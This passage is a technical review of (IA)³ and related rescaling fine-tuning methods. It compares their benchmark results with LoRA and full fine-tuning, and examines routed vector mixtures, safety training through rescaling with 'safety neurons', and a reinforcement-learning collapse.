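|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.333 | 0.844 |
| (IA)³ | 0.874 | 0.881 |
| "ReFT" | 0.889 | 0.881 |
| LoRA | 0.909 | 0.891 |

Nwaiwu uses the name "ReFT" (representation fine-tuning) for training the normalization layers and the final classifier, a method related to SSF. The name usually refers to a method that edits a model's hidden representations. Nwaiwu's version did at least as well as (IA)³ on both tasks.

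These differences come from a single run per method, all at the same learning rate. Full fine-tuning had an accuracy of exactly 50% on the Amazon reviews, as if the model gave every review the same label. Nwaiwu attributes this failure to overfitting, but a learning rate too high for full fine-tuning is at least as likely a cause.

A further problem with the (IA)³ result is that the test left out the multipliers on the feed-forward neurons. Subtracting the classifier's parameters from the reported count leaves 9,216 multipliers, or two vectors of 768 entries in each of the six layers. A feed-forward vector alone would need 3,072 entries per layer.

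*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) used a more recent decoder model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its four smallest datasets each have between 250 and 700 training examples, still several times as many as T-Few had.

| Score (%) | Training examples | Untrained model | (IA)³ | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 250 | 47.0 | 68.9 | 83.9 |
| COPA | 400 | 73.8 | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| WSC | 554 | 43.6 | 42.0 | 53.6 |
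| SVAMP (simple math problems) | 700 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 88.0 |

LoRA is ahead on all four, by a wide margin on CB and WSC. But in a separate experiment with longer training and five random seeds, LoRA was much less reliable than (IA)³. On CB, LoRA averaged 84.6 with a standard deviation of 13.0, compared with 64.7 and 3.3 for (IA)³. On WSC, LoRA averaged 24.2 with a standard deviation of 25.8, compared with 37.1 and 3.2 for (IA)³. Some of the LoRA runs on WSC evidently collapsed.

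Two details of the setup put (IA)³ at a disadvantage. The first is again the parameter count. Belanec and colleagues report 196,608 trained parameters, but the full method needs 524,288 on a model of this shape. The reported count fits a feed-forward vector with 4,096 entries per layer, the width of the residual stream, instead of one entry for each of the 14,336 neurons. That vector must therefore have rescaled the feed-forward output instead of the neurons, much as RED does but without the shift that RED depends on.

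The learning rate was also very low for rescaling. Belanec and colleagues used 0.00005 for every method, while T-Few used 0.003. Their optimizer, AdamW, usually changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. Ten passes through the CB training data took about 570 steps, so a multiplier that started at 1 could end only between about 0.97 and 1.03. This also helps explain why the (IA)³ results varied so little.

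An experiment outside language tasks shows how much the learning rate can matter. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which adapts a pretrained model to predict brain activity, the best learning rate was 0.01 for (IA)³ and 0.0006 for LoRA. At LoRA's rate, (IA)³ would have been near the bottom of its range. With each method at its best rate, (IA)³ achieved 62% of LoRA's improvement with 0.64% as many parameters.

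Practitioners have largely stopped using (IA)³. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls LoRA the standard method and lists (IA)³ as "deprecated", citing its limited capacity. The comparisons above don't justify that verdict for tasks with a few dozen examples, because the two on language tasks used incomplete or misplaced vectors, an untuned learning rate and hundreds of examples.

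## Is rescaling enough for instruction tuning?

T-Few started with a model that already followed prompts and trained a separate set of vectors for each new task. Instruction tuning is a harder test. It trains a model on many tasks written as prompts so that the model can handle tasks it has never seen. To replace full fine-tuning, a single set of vectors has to turn a model that only predicts the next token into one that follows prompts, and it has to work for every task.

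Sharing one set of multipliers across tasks leads to conflicts, because every token in a batch contributes to each multiplier's gradient. If a neuron makes short answers more likely, a larger multiplier helps with yes-or-no questions and hurts with summaries. The gradients from the two tasks partly cancel, and the multiplier ends up at a compromise that may suit neither task.

### One set of vectors for all tasks

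Zadouri, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing Mixture of Experts to the Limit*, tested this on T5+LM, the starting point for T0. They trained it on P3, the collection of prompted datasets behind T0, and evaluated it without examples in the prompt on eight of the nine datasets that Liu and colleagues used for T-Few. Guessing would average 42.7% on these eight.

The table gives the average accuracy for three model sizes. In the "mixture" rows, the model has several sets of (IA)³ vectors and blends them differently for each token.

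| Average accuracy (%) | 770M | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ | 50.4 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 52.3 | 57.5 | – |
| Mixture of 10 vector sets | 52.5 | 59.9 | 62.3 |
| Mixture of 30 vector sets | 51.2 | 60.6 | 62.2 |
| Mixture of 60 vector sets | 53.6 | 59.8 | 64.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.0 | 60.1 | 65.0 |

At 3B parameters, plain (IA)³ got about 60% of the way from guessing to full fine-tuning, and LoRA got 85% of the way. Training one set of vectors can evidently teach a raw model a good deal about following prompts, but it falls well short of full fine-tuning. The gap was 5.6 points at 770M, 7.2 at 3B and 5.9 at 11B, so larger models didn't close it.

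At 3B parameters, the mixture closed the gap with full fine-tuning. Zadouri and colleagues report that 30 sets of vectors improved on plain (IA)³ by 14.57%, a relative gain equal to 7.7 percentage points. At 11B, 60 sets gained 5.0 points and ended one point behind full fine-tuning. At 770M, 60 sets made up only 3.2 points of the 5.6-point gap.

### How the mixture works

The method is called Mixture of Vectors (MoV). It adds a small trained matrix, the router, which decides how much each set of vectors counts. Let x be the hidden state of a token, a the activation to rescale, and l₁ to l_n the n learned vectors for that activation. The model computes

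s = softmax(Wᵀx)

l(x) = s₁l₁ + s₂l₂ + … + s_n l_n

output = l(x) ⊙ a

The router's matrix W has one column per set. The dot product of a column with x gives that set's score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. The model multiplies the activation by the weighted average of the vectors. Training updates the vectors and the router, while T5's own parameters stay frozen.

Suppose there are two sets, with the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the activation is (2, 4). If the router gives one token the weights 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted average of the vectors is (1.5, 0.5) and the output is (3, 2). If another token with the same activation gets the weights 0.25 and 0.75, the output is (1, 6). A static vector would give both tokens the same output, and the plain average of the two vectors, (1, 1), would leave the activation unchanged.

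This makes new functions possible. An earlier example had a neuron that computed ReLU(a + b − 0.5), where a was 1 if the input had property A and b was 1 if it had property B. No fixed multipliers could make it respond only when exactly one of the properties was present, but two vector sets and a router can. This works if one set multiplies both channels by 5.5, the other multiplies both by −0.5, and the router's score is −1.1(a + b) for the first set and zero for the second.

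| Properties present | Weight of the 5.5 set | Averaged multiplier | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |

The router in this example reads the sum a + b, but it could have learned to read any other direction. In T5-3B, each of its columns has 2,048 trained weights and can point in any direction in the residual stream, including along a feature that no single channel isolates. A router could learn to detect French text using the direction (1, 1) from the two-channel example and apply different multipliers to that text. But it would still multiply whole channels, so in a French text about a dog it couldn't strengthen only the "French" feature.

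MoV therefore learns new detectors that determine when to scale existing channels up or down, as well as the scaling factors themselves. This makes its success weaker evidence than success with plain (IA)³ would be that pretraining had already built everything the new tasks need. As with other input-dependent rescaling, MoV's scaling also can't be merged into the model's weights.

### What the routing contributes

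Zadouri and colleagues also tried a router whose only input is an embedding of the whole prompt, computed by a separate model, so that every token gets the same weights. They excluded ANLI from this test. On the other seven datasets, the 3B model averaged 55.6% with plain (IA)³, 57.8% with prompt-level routing and 62.9% with token-level routing. The 11B model averaged 61.5%, 64.1% and 64.7% respectively. Most of the gain at 11B therefore came from adjusting the multipliers to the whole prompt, while the 3B model gained much more from adjusting them for each token.

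Blending the sets also improves accuracy. In a 3B model with 10 sets, accuracy fell from 59.9% to 57.5% when the router could use only the two highest-scoring sets for each token, and to 54.9% when it could use only one. Adding a loss that encouraged even use of the sets lowered the two-set version's accuracy by another 1.5 points.

Going from two sets to five raised the average score from 53.3%, hardly more than plain (IA)³, to 59.0%. Beyond 10 sets, the scores at all three model sizes vary by about a point without a steady trend, so the half-point lead of 30 sets over full fine-tuning at 3B means little.

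With large batches, the router tended to settle on a single set and leave the others unused. In a run with 2,048 examples per batch, accuracy declined after 5,000 steps to about the level of plain (IA)³. This suggests that extra trainable parameters help only if the router keeps using several sets.

Input-dependence doesn't always help. *Mitigating the Reasoning Tax in Vision-Language Fine-Tuning with Input-Adaptive Depth Aggregation* (2026) describes a method that combines the outputs of different layers in a model for images and text. Routing by the whole input averaged 69.1, compared with 67.9 for routing by token. Making a further gate depend on the input, instead of learning one fixed value, lowered the average to 64.0. The mechanism differs from MoV's, but the result is a reason to test each use of input-dependence separately.

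### Was the comparison fair to plain (IA)³?

Zadouri and colleagues trained (IA)³, LoRA and the mixtures at a learning rate of 0.0003, which they chose because it suited the mixtures. Liu and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for (IA)³. At the lower rate, a multiplier can move by a full unit in about 3,300 steps, and training lasted 500,000, so the rate didn't simply hold the multipliers near one, the way a low rate probably did in *PEFT-Bench*. It may still have led to worse vectors than a higher rate would have.

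The full fine-tuning baseline shows how much training settings can matter. The published T0-3B model averages 51.9% on the eight datasets, a point below plain (IA)³. When Zadouri and colleagues retrained it with a larger batch and a higher learning rate, it reached 60.1%. That 8.2-point gain is larger than the gap between plain (IA)³ and the best mixture, and they report no similar search for plain (IA)³.

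Experiments with offsets suggest the same thing. *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (He, 2024) trained a 3B T5+LM model on 707 tasks from another collection, tested it on 119 unseen ones, and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. BitFit, which trains only offsets, scored 1.3 at a learning rate of 0.00001, 35.0 at 0.0001, 41.5 at 0.0005 and 20.8 at 0.001. Full fine-tuning reached 47.8. The study didn't include (IA)³, but BitFit trains about as few parameters, and its score halved when the learning rate was doubled from its best value.

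LoRA came close to full fine-tuning in the same study, scoring 47.1, but only at rank 512. At rank 8, its best score was 44.8. Instruction tuning may therefore benefit from more trained parameters, whether they multiply or add. Plain (IA)³ trains parameters equal to only 0.018% of the 3B model's weight count, compared with 0.3% for LoRA at rank 4.

With ten vector sets, the mixture trains 0.32% of the model's parameters, nearly the same share as LoRA, and scores 2.4 points higher. The published share for 30 sets, 0.68%, is probably too low. In the 770M and 11B models, each added set increases the reported share by about one and a half times the size of its vectors, presumably because the router also needs another column. In the 3B model, each added set increases it by only the size of the vectors. Counting the router in the same way would bring the share for 30 sets to about 0.8%.

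LoRA also benefits from routing, and the router seems to matter at least as much as the kind of module it routes. Two LoRA modules and a router, together 0.75% of the 3B model's parameters, reached 60.1% accuracy, about the same as 30 vector sets. At 770M, 10 LoRA modules reached 55.5%, higher than every vector mixture, but they used more parameters than any of those mixtures.

The choice of average also affects the ranking. Zadouri and colleagues took the median over prompt wordings for each dataset. Using the mean instead gives 3B results of 53.0% for (IA)³, 57.0% for LoRA, 58.8% for the mixture of 30 vector sets and 59.1% for full fine-tuning. The mixture no longer leads, but plain (IA)³ is still clearly last.

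Almost half of the mixture's 7.7-point gain comes from CB, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 78.6% on a test of only 56 questions. Plain (IA)³ did better than the 30 sets on WiC (55.4% against 51.1%) and HellaSwag (29.9% against 28.6%), although Zadouri and colleagues write that the improvement is consistent across all the unseen tasks.

### The same question with T-Few's settings

A separate study makes it less likely that the learning rate explains the whole gap. In *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization*, Caccia, Ponti and colleagues (2022) trained one set of (IA)³ vectors on T0's training tasks and then adapted it to each test task with a few examples. They used the settings and losses from the public T-Few code.

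| Average accuracy (%) | Starting from T5+LM (3B) | Starting from T0-3B |
|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 67.4 |

Starting from a model that had already received full multitask training raised (IA)³'s score by 3.8 points and LoRA's by only 1.4. The (IA)³ vectors were therefore a poorer substitute for that training than LoRA, even with their usual settings and examples of each test task. LoRA's score of 66.0% varied by 1.6 points between runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

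LoRA trained four times as many parameters as (IA)³ here, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead, because a LoRA with 16 times as many parameters again scored 65.4%. On T0-3B, a rank-1 LoRA that changed only the parts of the network that (IA)³ rescales scored 66.2%, the same as (IA)³. The vectors are weaker mainly when they are used for the instruction tuning itself.

Caccia and colleagues focused mostly on routing. They trained several LoRA modules and learned a separate combination of them for each task. Their best version also learned separate combinations for different blocks of each matrix. Starting from T5+LM, it reached 69.1%, about the same as the 68.9% they report for full multitask fine-tuning followed by LoRA.

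They then averaged all the modules into one before adapting it to the test tasks, and accuracy stayed at 69.1%. When they assigned modules to examples at random during multitask training, accuracy was only 66.0%, the same as for ordinary LoRA. Learned routing had evidently helped by reducing interference between tasks during training, and was no longer necessary afterwards.

Zadouri and colleagues didn't try averaging MoV's 30 vector sets into one and then training that set briefly. If accuracy held up, it would show that a static vector can express the solution and that plain (IA)³ only failed to find it. The LoRA experiment suggests that the brief training would be essential. The averaged LoRA module scored just 48.0% on unseen tasks without further training, but 58.0% after 1,000 more steps of multitask training, compared with 56.5% for ordinary LoRA.

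*MoR* (2024) trains one shared LoRA module with several scaling vectors and reports an average score 7.4% higher than LoRA's. These vectors rescale directions that LoRA learns, so we can't infer from this result how well rescaling the pretrained channels would work.

### Conversation and code

Static vectors look better in conversational tuning, where RED performed about as well as LoRA and full fine-tuning in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. But GPT-4 scored the responses, and a helpful tone and tidy format can raise its scores. Those are probably easier to bring out than the ability to solve a new kind of task.

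In *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models*, Ansell, Vulić and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 on instructions and tested its factual knowledge, reasoning, coding and performance in several languages. They found that updating a small, changing selection of individual weights beat (IA)³, LoRA and full fine-tuning on most tasks.

*Astraios* (Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of (IA)³ on code, is less informative than it looks. It tuned StarCoder, a family of code models with up to 16 billion weights, using (IA)³ and six other methods. At the largest size, (IA)³ solved 36.8% of the Python programming problems, close to the 38.5% for full fine-tuning. In a test of how well the models explain code, (IA)³ scored 16.2%, against 30.9% for full fine-tuning.

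But training lasted only 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. With a typical optimizer, a multiplier that started at one could end only between about 0.98 and 1.02. Zhuo and colleagues also report that the loss for (IA)³ barely changed. The (IA)³ scores therefore probably reflect StarCoder's ability before tuning more than what rescaling can do.

A newer study, *SynMOE* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated every run five times. It gave code models four sets of (IA)³ vectors and a router that also takes each token's grammatical role in the program as input. It trained the models on one task at a time, so the vectors weren't shared across tasks.

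Without the grammatical labels, the method is a plain mixture of vectors. It beat static (IA)³ in all eight combinations of model and task, but only by about one point on average (range 0.3 to 2.6). Routing added at least seven points in the 3B instruction-tuning experiment. The smaller gain here fits the idea that routing helps most when tasks compete for the same multipliers, though better-tuned learning rates may also have left less to improve.

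The results for completing a line of Java code also differ between models:

| Lines completed exactly (%) | CodeGPT (125M) | Deepseek-Coder (1.3B) | Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static (IA)³ | 26.2 | 41.4 | 43.2 |
| Four routed sets, no labels | 27.7 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| LoRA | 28.6 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 30.2 | 42.5 | 42.9 |

With CodeGPT, static (IA)³ was four points behind full fine-tuning. With the two larger and more recent models, it was slightly ahead of LoRA, and with Qwen2.5-Coder it also slightly beat full fine-tuning. Perhaps these models had learned so much about Java in pretraining that fine-tuning had little to add. The same may be true of instruction tuning on current models, but results on T5 can't show whether it is, because T5's pretraining included far less text that resembles instructions and answers.

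## Can a model be made safer by rescaling alone?

Safe behavior, like a helpful tone in conversation, may be easy to bring out of a pretrained model. Its training data almost certainly included many refusals and warnings, but the model doesn't reliably produce them in response to harmful requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained three models to respond safely to such requests using only rescaling vectors on the feed-forward neurons.

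### Preference training with frozen weights

The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Each neuron had one multiplier, for a total of 352,256 in Llama 2, equal to about 0.005% of the model's weight count. Keys and values had no multipliers. The multipliers were trained first on 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots, then on about 42,500 pairs of replies to people who were trying to get harmful answers. One reply in each pair was labelled as less harmful.

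The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one reply over another. For a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, and π_ref is the reply's probability under a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is 0.1 in this study and is unrelated to the shifts in SSF.

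At the start of training, the two models give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other reply, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends on how much the probabilities have changed since the start of training, so it is no lower when the preferred reply was already likely.

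Chen and colleagues measured harm with a separate model that scores each reply, giving safer replies lower scores. A list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, and a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. The table shows average scores on 200 questions from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing how models respond to harmful requests.

| Average harm score (lower is safer) | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
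|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.2 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| After conversation training | −2.4 | −7.6 | −8.2 |
| After preference training | −11.8 | −13.5 | −13.6 |

Rescaling alone therefore made all three models much safer by this measure. Conversation training did not always help. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it worsened Mistral's score from −1.1 to 3.7. Preference training then improved the score to −6.1.

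Llama 2 Chat, Meta's safety-trained version of the model, scores −14.0 on BeaverTails, so the multipliers covered 14.0 of the 16.2 points between the base model and Llama 2 Chat. This comparison is only rough, because a proper test of rescaling against full fine-tuning would require training both on the same conversations and preference pairs.

The models' general language ability barely declined during preference training. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 5.4 to 5.5 in Llama 2 and from 7.5 to 7.9 in Gemma. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model has also started to refuse harmless questions.

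### Finding the neurons that changed

Chen and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible. They had the conversation-trained model answer 200 prompts, ran both it and the preference-trained model on the resulting text, and compared each neuron's activations. A neuron's change score is

S = √( average of (a_before − a_after)² )

where the average runs over the generated tokens. If a neuron's activations on two tokens were 2 and 1 before preference training and 1 and 1 after it, the score is √(1/2) = 0.71.

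To test whether the highest-scoring neurons mattered, they copied those neurons' activations from the safer model into the less safe one. For each token of the reply, they ran the safer model on the text so far and recorded these activations. They then ran the less safe model on the same text, with the recorded activations in place of its own, to generate the next token.

Copying the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, gave the conversation-trained models over 90% of the preference-trained models' safety score on BeaverTails. That figure includes the safety the conversation-trained models already had, which for Gemma was 60% of the preference-trained model's score. The next table, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of the improvement from preference training that the copied activations restored.

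| Share of improvement restored (%) | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102 | 104 | 81 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 87 | 82 | 74 |
| Gemma 7B | 81 | 67 | 71 | 77 |

The average is 84%, still a large effect for so few neurons. The effect also carried over to test sets that Chen and colleagues hadn't used to find the neurons. The study's 2025 revision, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps the figure of over 90% and applies it to several benchmarks.

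Copying 20,000 randomly chosen neurons, with the same number from each layer, had no effect. This control is weaker than it looks because most of the random neurons had barely changed, so copying them gave the model nearly the same activations it already had. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, and the cutoff for the top 20,000 was about 0.035. The test shows that the change is concentrated in relatively few neurons, but not that those neurons deal specifically with safety.

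The safety neurons' write directions don't suggest a role in safety. Chen and colleagues found that the top neurons make food words, conjunctions and closing brackets more likely, among other things. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activations whether a reply would be harmful. It did almost as well with random neurons as with safety neurons, so information about harm is evidently available throughout the network. On new test sets, its accuracy was 79.4% with 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% with 1,500 random ones. The gap was larger with only 150 neurons (77.8% against 75.0%).

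Five training runs with different random seeds found nearly the same neurons, with an overlap above 95%. Rescaling makes such agreement more likely because every multiplier starts at one, so the seed probably changed little apart from the order of the training examples.

### What copying activations can't show

A neuron's activation can change even if its own multiplier doesn't. Let h be the activation before rescaling and l the multiplier, and let h′ and l′ be their values after preference training. The change is

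l′h′ − lh = (l′ − l)h + l′(h′ − h)

The first term comes from the neuron's own multiplier and the second from changes in earlier layers. The change score combines the two, so a "safety neuron" may only be passing on a change that began in an earlier layer. For example, if both multipliers are 1 and h falls from 2 to 1, the neuron gets a high change score even though training didn't change its multiplier. On the same text, the second term is always zero only in the first layer, which has no rescaled neurons before it.

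In the copying experiment, the safer model recomputes the copied activations for every token using all of its multipliers, so they can contain its assessment of the request. Fixed multipliers on the same 20,000 neurons might improve safety much less. A more direct test would keep the new multipliers for those neurons and reset all the others to their values before preference training.

The score also favors neurons that are already strongly active. Cutting a neuron's multiplier by 10% changes an activation of 4 by 0.4, while doubling the multiplier of a neuron with an activation of 0.1 changes it by only 0.1. The first neuron ranks higher even though its multiplier changed less.

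The training settings may have added to this, because they included weight decay. If the decay applied to the vectors in the usual way, it would have shrunk a multiplier that received no gradient by about 5% during preference training. The most active neurons would then show the largest changes whatever the training data were about.

### Neurons shared with helpfulness

This matters for the study's explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can accompany safety training. Chen and colleagues repeated the preference training with data that rewarded helpful replies and ranked the neurons again. About 15,000 neurons appeared in both sets, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 would share about 1,100. Preference training on reasoning or on extracting information from text produced much less similar rankings, so strong activation can't easily explain all of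 the overlap.

They then swapped activations on the shared neurons. In the results, a rise in the first column means less safe replies, and a rise in the second means more helpful ones.

| Model and source of the copied activations | Change in harm | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: helpful model into safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama 2: safe model into helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
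| Mistral: helpful model into safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral: safe model into helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma: helpful model into safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma: safe model into helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons. If so, a single fixed multiplier per neuron would have to be a compromise between the two, as it is between conflicting tasks in instruction tuning.

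But the experiment measured both safety and helpfulness on BeaverTails. When someone asks how to do something dangerous, a refusal is safer but less helpful, in the narrow sense that it doesn't answer the question, so the test has some trade-off built in. The experiment would be better evidence about the alignment tax if it also measured helpfulness on ordinary questions, where a good reply can be both safe and helpful.

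### Preference training of all the weights

Chen and colleagues chose (IA)³ because it leaves each neuron's weights unchanged, so they could compare the same neuron before and after training. This makes the study good evidence that gating can be enough to make a model safer. It can't show that ordinary safety training works by gating, because (IA)³ can only rescale activations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train all the weights and that how this affects safety neurons is unknown.

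*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied that case in GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from the residual stream, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They then picked the 128 neurons whose write directions were closest to it. Many of these neurons promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting a multiple of one neuron's write direction from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

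DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The weights barely changed, and the toxic neurons kept nearly the same read and write directions. They fired less because earlier layers sent them a slightly different input. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons rather than removing them.

Most of the shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive. GPT-2 uses GELU, which gives such neurons small negative activations instead of zero. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO changes its write direction by (−0.02, 0), the neuron adds an extra (0.002, 0) to the residual stream. A thousand neurons like this add an extra (2, 0), which can be enough to keep a later neuron from firing.

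DPO gated the toxic neurons by this report's definition, since they do what they did before but less strongly. But it did so by turning the write directions of the earlier neurons, which (IA)³ can't do. Rescaling could perhaps produce a similar shift by combining neurons whose activations are nearly constant. Each such neuron writes a nearly constant vector, and its multiplier sets the vector's length. With 4,096 neurons per layer and only 1,024 channels in the residual stream, a mixture of these vectors could in principle point in almost any direction. Lee and colleagues suggest the simpler test of training only the offsets and seeing whether toxicity falls in the same way.

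Lee also worked on a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), that corrects part of this account. The team applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three newer models, then set toxic neurons in the original models to their average activations after DPO. Doing this for the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

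The rest came from small changes across the whole network. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxicity direction and the others moved toward it, so DPO's effect was the difference between two large sums. When all the neurons that had moved away were set to their new average activations, this reproduced at least the full effect of DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, 94% of it in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

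Yang and colleagues also adjusted neurons' activations without any training, based on whether their write directions pointed toward or away from toxicity. With suitable settings, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the text matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less well. The method is closer to a shift than to a multiplier, but the result is direct evidence that changing the activations of existing neurons can reduce toxicity as much as DPO, which updates every weight.

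The results of Chen and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies chose neurons differently. Chen and colleagues took the neurons that changed most, and these mostly promoted harmless words. Yang and colleagues took the neurons that promote toxic words and found that they contributed little. In both studies, most of the effect came from neurons other than those that promote harmful content. It is still unclear why 3 to 6% of neurons could account for so much of the effect in one study when the other found it spread over about half of them. Rescaling may concentrate the change more than full training does, but the studies also used different models, data and measures of harm.

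### Do safety neurons have a fixed location?

Newer studies disagree about whether a model has a definite set of safety neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for neurons whose removal consistently changes how a model processes harmful requests. These neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters and were mostly in attention and in early layers. Training only these neurons made models much safer. *Tripwire* (2026) found almost no safety neurons in early layers. In Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, they were most common in layers 12 to 16. Chen and colleagues found theirs mostly in the deep layers of Llama 2 and Mistral, but in the first and last layers of Gemma.

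These studies don't all mean the same thing by "neuron". Zhao and colleagues, for example, count rows and columns of the attention matrices, which Chen and colleagues left out. A single method can also give different answers with different sets of harmful requests. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied Zhao and colleagues' method with ten such sets. Across four models, between 48% and 62% of the neurons that appeared in at least one result appeared in all ten.

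That is a fair amount of agreement, given that a single differing dataset can lower the ratio. But when Li and colleagues removed the neurons that also mattered for harmless requests, the ratio fell to between 0.14 and 0.19. Most of the stable neurons were evidently ones that the models use for requests in general.

Li and colleagues didn't test the method of Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' five runs agreed with each other, but they all used the same preference data, so their agreement doesn't answer the objection. Chen and colleagues did use several sets of prompts to search for neurons, and found that similar kinds of prompts led to neurons with similar effects. This fits the idea that the result depends partly on the data.

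The strongest recent evidence that safety is localized comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which itself uses rescaling. *SafeSeek* attached a multiplier to each attention head and neuron and trained it to be either zero or one, with the model's weights frozen. The loss rewards the model for behaving as before on safety data and penalizes every multiplier that stays at one, so only the parts needed for that behavior should remain. This left 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. When Yu and colleagues excluded these parts from later helpfulness training, the model kept 96.5% of its safety.

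*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also reports that a small set of neurons, shared across languages, controls refusals. Its evidence includes the effects of activating and suppressing these neurons, which is more convincing than ranking neurons by how much they changed.

Switching neurons off is sometimes enough to make a model safer. Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, reports that later training for skills such as reasoning can mask a model's safety training without erasing it. Removing neurons involved in reasoning, which is the same as setting their multipliers to zero, made harmful replies much rarer, while removing random neurons had no effect. However, Wang used LoRA to restore safety without giving up the reasoning.

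## Where does rescaling fall short, and why?

Rescaling can perform worse than another method for three reasons. It may lack capacity, meaning that no choice of multipliers would solve the task. Good multipliers may exist, but training may fail to find them. Or a fault in the setup may cause the software to train or test something other than the intended method. Only a lack of capacity is a limit of rescaling itself, and the scores alone usually don't show which reason applies.

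### A collapse in reinforcement learning

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already writes long chains of reasoning, on about 17,400 math problems. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. How strongly each solution counts depends on its advantage:

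A = (R − mean reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The table shows results on six sets of math and science problems. It gives both the published averages and the plain means of the six scores, because the two differ.

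| Accuracy (%) | Published average | Plain mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| LN tuning | 41.8 | 36.1 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| (IA)³ | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

DoRA combines LoRA with a trained vector that sets the lengths of the weight matrix's rows or columns. LN tuning trains only the normalization layers. MiLoRA and PiSSA are versions of LoRA that start from directions already present in the weight matrix.

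A lack of capacity can't explain why (IA)³ scores only 22.3 after reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum of expressive power, and that methods which train only vectors "lack the necessary plasticity to reorient reasoning circuits". But (IA)³ with every multiplier set to one is identical to the untrained model, which scores 40.5. Too little capacity could keep (IA)³ from improving on that score, but it couldn't make the score fall.

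The LN tuning result makes the capacity explanation even less likely. Qwen's normalization layers have scales but no offsets, so LN tuning also only rescales activations in this model, and its score stayed close to that of the untrained model. In a model of this shape (28 layers, each with 256 key channels, 256 value channels and 8,960 neurons), the full (IA)³ method has 265,216 multipliers, at least three times as many as LN tuning.

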